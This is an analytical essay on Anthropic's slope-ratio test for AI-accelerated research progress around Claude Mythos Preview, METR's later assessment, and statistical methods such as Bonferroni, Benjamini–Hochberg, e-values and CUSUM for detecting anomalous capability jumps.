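In April 2026, Anthropic tested for a change of slope to help decide whether a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, crossed its safety policy's two-years-in-one threshold for progress sped up by AI. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, because the company did not think AI had caused the speedup.

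### How Anthropic calculated the ratio

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It estimated the scores from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ordinary ECI scores.

For the trend, Anthropic took the best configuration of each of its own models and left out every model that didn't set a new company record. It then fitted a two-piece line and divided one slope by the other:

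slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change. Anthropic put the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best break date. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, announced two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

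Anthropic estimated error bars for the scores by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars for Mythos Preview are wide because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, but they are probably still too narrow because the samples share most of their data. The bars apply to individual scores, not to the ratio. At the latest breakpoint, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the ratio by about 0.4.

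Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to test whether the result held. The system card's description of the method says these experiments confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but the card's conclusion says the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the curve bent upward in every version, but by different amounts. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

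Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis. It refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This could happen if the index tends to overestimate new models until harder benchmarks arrive. The walk-forward analysis is probably the most useful check in the system card because it comes closest to measuring a false-alarm rate, but the card doesn't report the result.

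Even if Mythos Preview had shown the largest apparent break, that would have been weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's frontier had eight earlier models. If fitting an early slope requires at least three of them, only five can serve as comparisons. Ranking first among six models gives a p-value of 1/6 in a rank test.

### How one step becomes a slope

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model in the late segment. The late line passes exactly through its score, so there is no scatter to show how reliable the slope is. The slope is a rise divided by the time it took, which makes the ratio very sensitive to the release date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview one month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3.

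When the late segment contains only one model, the ratio is:

ratio = 1 + J / (b × L)

Here J is the number of points by which the model exceeds the old trend, b is the old slope, and L is the time since the breakpoint. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its next model, puts the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old line. Depending on L, those 5.8 points give very different ratios:

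| Time from breakpoint to new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.1 |
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 3 months | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The excess over the trend, 5.8 points, is a steadier measure. It equals about five months of progress at the old slope. A release one month later would have reduced it to 4.7 points, or about four months.

The two system cards don't quite agree. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are dated 61 days apart, as their announcements were, a ratio of 4.3 implies an excess of 8.6 points. Anthropic may have re-estimated the index between the two cards or dated Mythos Preview differently. Either way, the reported ratio is hard to reconstruct.

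The 5.8-point excess can also be checked with an ordinary significance test. With eight earlier models, evenly spaced in time, the excess is anomalous at a 5% false-alarm rate if the scatter around the fitted line is below about 2.4 points, and at 1% if it is below about 1.5. Anthropic describes its historical trend as steady but doesn't give the scatter. The separate lines fitted to the public ECI records before and after September 2024 have a scatter of about 1.1 points. If the scatter around Anthropic's line were similar, the p-value for Mythos Preview would be about 0.003. Mythos Preview was therefore probably a real departure from Anthropic's earlier trend, though one model can't show that the slope had changed.

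Over such a short period, a slope ratio of 2 is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The old trend adds only 2.3 points in two months, so any model 2.3 points above the line would have a ratio of 2. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the old line, and Anthropic called this within the error bars of the historical trend. Without Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 would have had a slope ratio of about 1.4.

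### Was Mythos Preview unusual on public scores?

The technology writer Ramez Naam objected that Mythos Preview is close to the trend once its score is converted to the public scale. He made the conversion with help from a Claude model. If he is right, the bend could come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. The company may also work harder on skills its internal tests measure, which would raise its AECI scores more than its scores on outside tests.

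One reply is that the conversion may contain mistakes. Naam's graph has a score for Claude 3 Opus that differs from the public one, although most of the other points match public scores. The weak connection between internal and public benchmarks also makes any conversion uncertain.

The two results are compatible because Naam compared Mythos Preview with the whole industry, while Anthropic compared it with earlier Anthropic models. A company that has fallen behind can take an unusually large step and end up on the industry trend. Such a step would still be a jump for Anthropic, but it would be a poor reason to expect faster progress across the industry.

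### What later models added

Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. Using only records is a sensible way to measure the frontier, but here it excluded the first new evidence on whether the faster pace would last. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend, yet it could not lower the ratio.

Opus 4.7 may not have been a fair test, however. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a larger class of model than Opus, which would raise Anthropic's record once even if neither class was improving faster than before. Opus 4.7 also came too soon to show how much Mythos Preview helped Anthropic's researchers, who had only been using it widely since 24 February.

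Later estimates used more models. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest class, estimated about 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then added unreleased models and found the ratio of 1.9 since October 2025. The newest three are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October.

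METR's ratio of 1.9 is smaller than Anthropic's 4.3 but is better evidence of a lasting change, because it covers a whole year. If Mythos Preview had been a single step of 5.8 points halfway through that year, with the old pace before and after it, the ratio would have been about 1.4 or 1.5, depending on when the other models arrived. Anthropic had to gain more ground on the old trend after April to reach 1.9. However, if METR chose October 2025 as the starting point because the data bend there, its ratio is somewhat too high, as it would be after any search for a break.

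The later models don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. Using redrawn versions of METR's graph, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. The difference would matter for a forecast, since METR's trend adds about 29 points in the following year and the alternative adds about 25.

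Two of the unreleased entries on the graph have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of those models. If so, the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR's published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty. Overall, METR judged the speedup to be about 2 for well-specified tasks only, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

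METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index relies too much on tasks with checkable answers. It could be too low if growth has sped up again very recently. METR added that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

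Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues instead that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But Naam used little data from Anthropic, because the company had not published comparable figures. His argument is a reason not to read a doubling on the AECI as a doubling in useful work, and it leaves open whether AECI scores started rising faster.

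### Did AI cause the speedup?

A slope ratio can't identify the cause of a bend, which could be a larger model, a new training method, more staff or help from AI. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence about the source of the gains came from interviews with the people involved, who said they had made the important advances without much help from the AI models available at the time. The company couldn't publish the details, but it gave more of them to external reviewers. Such interviews work best when the gains come from a few identifiable breakthroughs. If AI had saved researchers a little time on thousands of small tasks, the benefit would be harder to trace to any particular advance.

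Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct, and it makes the test less useful as a warning, because by the time a model's contribution appears in the slope, the company will already have built the next model.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that overall progress had sped up much less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

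Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the effect of a fourfold gain much higher, at about 1.75 times the normal pace. The disagreement is easier to see with a simple formula:

speedup in progress = (productivity gain)^e

Anthropic's estimate implies that e is about 0.19, so a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate implies that e is about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold is enough to double the pace.

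The survey figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain what it had asked and how long people had spent answering, and to say so if it put little weight on the result. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses and said such quick reactions were unlikely to be reliable. The question gave a 1.25-times gain as an example, which could have influenced the answers.

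By the autumn, the self-reported gain with Anthropic's best internal model had reached about 12 times. Under the two values of e, a gain of that size would make progress 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast. METR's ratio of 1.9 is inside that range, so the polls are consistent with AI causing the whole speedup, but they are far too imprecise to confirm it.

Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, inferred from this that AI coding tools had at least doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. With the two values of e, a doubling of output would make progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, although Kwa's figure is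 a minimum.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that early claims about Mythos Preview had looked weaker once it checked them. Some employees thought the model had made major research contributions independently, but in some of these cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias in these checks. It followed up only the positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

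METR's assessment in November doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's conclusion in April. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. Lorica reports that METR tentatively put AI's share at about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

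The blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation for most of this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which argues that Anthropic's bend looks like OpenAI's in 2024. In both cases progress was roughly linear before and after the bend, and the slope roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI coding assistants, which were not yet good enough. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's bend is also visible in the public ECI, so it isn't just a product of the company's internal benchmarks.

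This explanation would account for the lower ratio of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, since those companies may already have had their speedup. It would also fit METR's concern that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the bend in late 2025 would have to come from using the method on a much larger scale rather than from adopting it. METR had interviews and internal records that could help separate the two causes, though outsiders can see little of that evidence.

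If reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, Anthropic's progress should stay roughly linear at the new rate, but the slope should keep rising if better models are increasingly helping to build their successors.

### Checking the evidence from outside

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before the slope ratio existed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It said that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and poorly framed, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

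Some of these problems recur in the Mythos Preview system card, which describes a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

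METR's most important criticism was that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. In the April system card, Anthropic relied mainly on its judgement that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It acknowledged that narrower abilities could still produce a dramatic acceleration but considered this unlikely. By November, METR had concluded that most of the speedup came from AI helping human researchers and that AI contributed little fully autonomously. If that is right, Anthropic was wrong to focus on whether AI could replace a researcher.

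Anthropic's wording about its research speedup became an issue in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public risk report as saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimates were too uncertain to establish reliably whether the true value was above or below 2.

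Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of them. Readers can redraw the AECI graph and test other trend lines, as dprkay did, but they must rely largely on METR's judgement about what caused the speedup.

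ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

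## How much a result should change one's mind

Anthropic's slope ratio came from one index, but a new model is usually released with scores on dozens of benchmarks, and an analyst can test each for a jump. Suppose there are 40 benchmarks, their steps are independent, and progress is ordinary on all of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the analyst should expect two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, so most ordinary releases would appear to show an anomalous jump on at least one benchmark.

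### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 40 benchmarks and an overall rate of 5%, the threshold for each benchmark is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each benchmark, so it is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 5%.

This raises the t-test's threshold for the next step from 5.5 points to 8.9 for a benchmark with the same 16 earlier steps as the running ECI series. The rank test is affected more. Because its p-value can't go below 1/(n + 1), it needs at least 799 earlier steps to reach 0.00125, which would take about 160 years at five records a year.

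The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, the third with 0.00375 and so on. The procedure flags the last p-value within its limit and every one before it. If ten benchmarks each have a p-value of 0.01, Bonferroni flags none, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags all ten because the tenth limit is 0.0125. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that controlling the false discovery rate is a much weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's, since it allows some false alarms as long as they are a small share of all alarms.

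The procedure also makes the rank test more useful. With 99 earlier steps, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so the test can flag a release if at least eight of the 40 benchmarks show their largest step ever. With 16 earlier steps, the test still can't flag any release.

### Benchmarks that move together

A model's scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, cites an analysis in which three underlying components explained most of the differences between models on eight standard benchmarks. A model that does unexpectedly well on one benchmark will therefore probably do so on others.

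If the steps on all 40 benchmarks are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 23%, down from 87% with independent benchmarks. The average is still two false alarms per release, so releases that have any false alarms have eight or nine on average. Jumps on nine benchmarks at once may therefore all reflect the same chance fluctuation.

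The Bonferroni correction remains valid under any correlation, but it becomes stricter than necessary. In this example, it holds the chance of a false alarm to 1.3%, when a significance level of about 0.006 per benchmark would have been strict enough to meet the 5% target. However, the analyst rarely knows the correlations well enough to relax the correction.

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps its guarantee if the tests are independent or if they are positively dependent in a certain technical sense, as benchmarks taken by the same model plausibly are. For arbitrary dependence, *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) gives the standard remedy, which is to divide the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40. That sum is 4.3, so the level falls from 5% to 1.2%. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*,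 show that for normally distributed statistics the guarantee weakens by only a bounded amount, however many tests there are, if correlations fade fast enough as tests get farther apart in a sequence. Benchmarks have no such sequence, and the correlation from general ability doesn't fade, so this result helps little here.

Testing a combined index once avoids the correction altogether, at the risk of averaging away a jump in a single skill.

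### Testing a jump because it looked large

Corrections for multiple tests assume that the analyst knows how many tests there were, which is hard to know when someone notices a striking score first and tests it afterwards. Suppose a series has 19 earlier steps, and an analyst runs the rank test only when a new step is the largest so far. The p-value is then always 0.05, so the test flags every step it is run on. The false-alarm rate is 5% for a release picked at random but 100% among the releases tested.

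In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere warns that the steamship *Great Eastern* came to his attention because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often jumps in technological progress occur.

The choice of measure creates the same problem. A commenter on another of Sempere's posts argued that a language model that continues the old trend in predicting text could still be a discontinuity in reasoning or writing code, and that any strategically important dimension counts. That may be right as a matter of risk, but when more dimensions count, an ordinary release is more likely to look anomalous on at least one of them.

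The simplest protection is to choose the series and the threshold in advance and test every record, including the unremarkable ones. Testing the model again on new benchmarks can expose a lucky score, but it can't rule out that the model is one of the better releases that ordinary progress occasionally produces, because such a model would do well on those benchmarks too.

### Checking every release

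Even an analyst with one series and a fixed rule has to repeat the test whenever a new record appears. With a 5% false-positive rate and five records a year, false alarms will occur about once every four years. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that for classical methods that assume a fixed sample size, the stated rate no longer holds if the analyst keeps adding data and stops as soon as the p-value is low enough.

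E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null model is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null model, on terms that a believer in the null model would accept. If the null model is true, a payout of $20 or more can happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1.

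For normally distributed steps, one such bet is:

e = exp(δz − δ²/2)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the new step exceeds the ordinary average, and δ is the number by which the analyst expects steps to exceed it on average if progress has changed. The formula gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observed step is under the changed distribution as under the ordinary one.

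After each release, the analyst multiplies the running product by the new e-value. Under the null model, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst looks or when they stop. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) attributes this guarantee to Ville's inequality and shows that an analyst who commits to a final release in advance can use a threshold below 20, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that release.

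The two newest ECI records show how this works. The nine steps between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro average 1.69 points, with a standard deviation of 0.76. If we treat these values as exact and set δ to 1, GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.4-point step has an e-value of 5.8. The next record, Claude Fable 5, added 0.8 points in the September edition of the index, which gives an e-value of 0.19. The product of the two e-values is 1.1, so the second record cancels almost all the evidence for larger steps.

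A running product has one drawback. In an ordinary period it shrinks, typically to about 0.0003 after 16 releases with these settings, and a real change would first have to win all of that back. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by starting again whenever the total falls below 1:

new total = e-value of the new step × max(old total, 1)

A CUSUM keeps restarting, so it will eventually give a false alarm. With a threshold of 100, it is guaranteed to run for an average of at least 100 ordinary releases before that happens, or about 20 years at the current pace. If steps become larger by one standard deviation, the total takes about nine releases to reach 100, which is almost two years. If they become larger by two standard deviations, it takes two or three releases.

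Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the chart to data whose distribution is unknown. They tested it on the points difference in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or below to more than 1. With the threshold set to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, the chart detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The team played 82 games a season, so evidence accumulated much faster than it would from five records a year.

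None of this protects against selective reporting. Ramdas and Wang note that if someone has removed the unfavourable results, every method based on the remaining data fails, including theirs.

### From a p-value to a probability

A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a jump when progress is ordinary. To get the probability that a flagged jump is a real anomaly, the analyst also needs a prior, the probability they gave to an anomaly before seeing the result.

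Suppose 2% of releases are real anomalies, the test has a power of 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are anomalous and the test detects 12 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 ordinary releases. So 12 of the 61 flagged releases, or about 20%, are anomalous. A flag makes an anomaly about ten times as probable as it was before the test, but the release is still more likely to be ordinary.

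A positive result multiplies the prior odds by the test's power divided by its false-alarm rate, which here is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so prior odds of 1 to 49 become 12 to 49.

The 20% is an average over all positive results, and a step far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one that barely passes. If ordinary steps are normally distributed with a known average and standard deviation, a power of 60% corresponds to a δ of 1.9 in the e-value formula. A step exactly at the threshold (z = 1.64) then has a likelihood ratio of 3.7, which raises the probability of an anomaly from 2% to 7%. A step three standard deviations above the average has a p-value of about 1 in 700 and a likelihood ratio of 49, which raises the probability from 2% to only 50%.

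### Where the prior could come from

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are. AI Impacts had deliberately looked for jumps, so he instead used 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big. AI Impacts had found a large, robust discontinuity in about a third of its trends, so he reduced the 12 to 4, or about 10% of the 50 technologies after rounding.

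To turn this into a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology took to have its first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Leaving out printing, the average was 88 years, or about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. For AI, he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity and a 2% chance each year if it does, though he describes this adjustment as unprincipled. Together, the two AI figures imply a chance of about 0.6% a year.

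The judgements behind these figures are debatable. A commenter from AI Impacts pointed out that the organisation had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found discontinuities in only three, whereas Sempere had judged seven of the eight plausibly big discontinuities. Another commenter doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change means much, because with enough archival data almost anything looks continuous in hindsight. On that view, the useful question is whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed trend. In his earlier work on the time needed to travel around the world, Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's orbit was worth 1 extra year of progress on a linear scale and 27.5 on a logarithmic one.

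Shah and colleagues argue for a low prior on jumps in progress. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, it splits into many smaller ones. If overall progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace each other, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and their surprises tend to cancel out. They also cite a study that predicted average performance across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. They found very few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% on a task in one jump, and their two examples each involved an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

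These arguments are good reasons to expect few enormous jumps in general ability, but they don't provide a number for the calculation above. Shah and colleagues claim only that capability is approximately continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. They explicitly allow for capability to change suddenly over time if the inputs do, and a series of records ordered by release date can't distinguish this from a sudden change relative to inputs. The arguments also aren't fully independent of Sempere's work, since both rely partly on AI Impacts, which considers the base rate of large discontinuities low. But in *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Sempere objected that his rate of big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% that others were using.

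Past technologies may also be the wrong reference class. Sempere says his figures might apply only while humans do the research. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift would make the historical record a poor guide, and that a radically different training technique could produce a discontinuous improvement, though they think this unlikely. The first reasoning models, released seven months before their paper, arguably used such a technique.

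Size is a more immediate problem. A large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense is a century of progress in one step, while o1-mini's step was worth about two years. For steps of that size, the ECI series itself is a closer reference class, and 2 of its 16 steps were far larger than the rest. With the same power and false-alarm rate as before, the priors lead to very different conclusions:

| Prior | Chance per record | After a positive result | After a negative result |
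|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's rate for AI, at five records a year | 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| The example above | 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Two of 16 ECI steps | 12.5% | 63% | 6% |

The first and last rows concern jumps of very different sizes, so they don't contradict each other. The last row is still uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of large steps runs from 1.6% to 38%, which would put the probability after a positive result anywhere from 16% to 88%. An analyst should therefore report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own prior.

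### When "not anomalous" means "not detectable"

Hemerik stresses that one should conclude nothing when a test fails to reject the null model. A negative result should be more reassuring when the test has more power, which an analyst can calculate before seeing the data.

Suppose ordinary steps are normally distributed and an anomalous step is three times the usual size on average, with the same spread. The answer depends on how variable ordinary steps are. Without its two largest steps, the ECI series has a standard deviation of about half its average, so a tripled step is 4 standard deviations above normal. With them, the standard deviation is about 0.8 times the average, and a tripled step is only 2.5 above. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests would detect the anomaly this often:

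| Ordinary steps | Earlier steps | t-test | Single-peak bound | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5 | 91% | 83% | 0% |
| Regular | 16 | 98% | 86% | 0% |
| Regular | 50 | 99% | 87% | 98% |
| Variable | 5 | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| Variable | 16 | 75% | 41% | 0% |
| Variable | 50 | 79% | 39% | 73% |

The single-peak bound here treats the estimated average and standard deviation as exact, so with five steps its false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed.

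The rank test has nearly as much power as the t-test with 50 earlier steps, but none with 5 or 16. With so few steps, a negative result gives no information, so someone who gave an anomaly a 2% chance before the test should still give it 2% afterwards.

More data doesn't increase the power of the single-peak bound when steps are variable. The bound's threshold is 2.8 standard deviations above the average and the typical anomaly is only 2.5 above it, so the power would be 38% even if the analyst knew the baseline perfectly. With few steps, the analyst sometimes underestimates the standard deviation and detects the anomaly by luck. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the bound has a power of 6% with 16 regular steps.

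The t-test looks best throughout, but the calculation favours it by assuming the normal distribution it needs.

A negative result is more useful if the analyst also reports the smallest anomaly the test would probably have found. For the next ECI record, with all 16 steps as the baseline, the t-test has 80% power only against anomalies that average at least 7.1 points, which is larger than any step so far. The single-peak bound reaches 80% power only at 8.9 points, and the rank test doesn't reach it at any size. A result of "not anomalous" would therefore mean, at most, that the step was probably not the largest jump in the series by a clear margin.

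### Letting the costs set the rate

The usual 5% significance threshold has no special justification for monitoring AI. Scientists often consider false alarms worse than misses, because they publish discoveries and seldom publish null results. For a safety team, missing an anomalous jump may be much worse than investigating an ordinary one.

If π is the prior probability of an anomaly, an alarm is worth raising when:

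likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a 2% prior and a δ of 1.9, as in the earlier example, the best false-alarm rate depends heavily on the costs:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.13% | 14% |
| 20 times | 8% | 68% |
| 100 times | 28% | 91% |

A 5% false-alarm rate is the right choice if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody knows precisely how bad each error is, but choosing a rate from even a rough guess is better than copying one from another field.

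How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Shah and colleagues say that emergency efforts to deal with surprises may be feasible occasionally, but are too expensive to be a general strategy. A 28% rate would mean more than one false alarm a year at the current pace of records. That would be acceptable if each alarm led to a week of extra evaluations, but not if each one halted a training run. A laboratory can use two thresholds on the same series, a low one for starting an investigation and a much higher one for stopping work.
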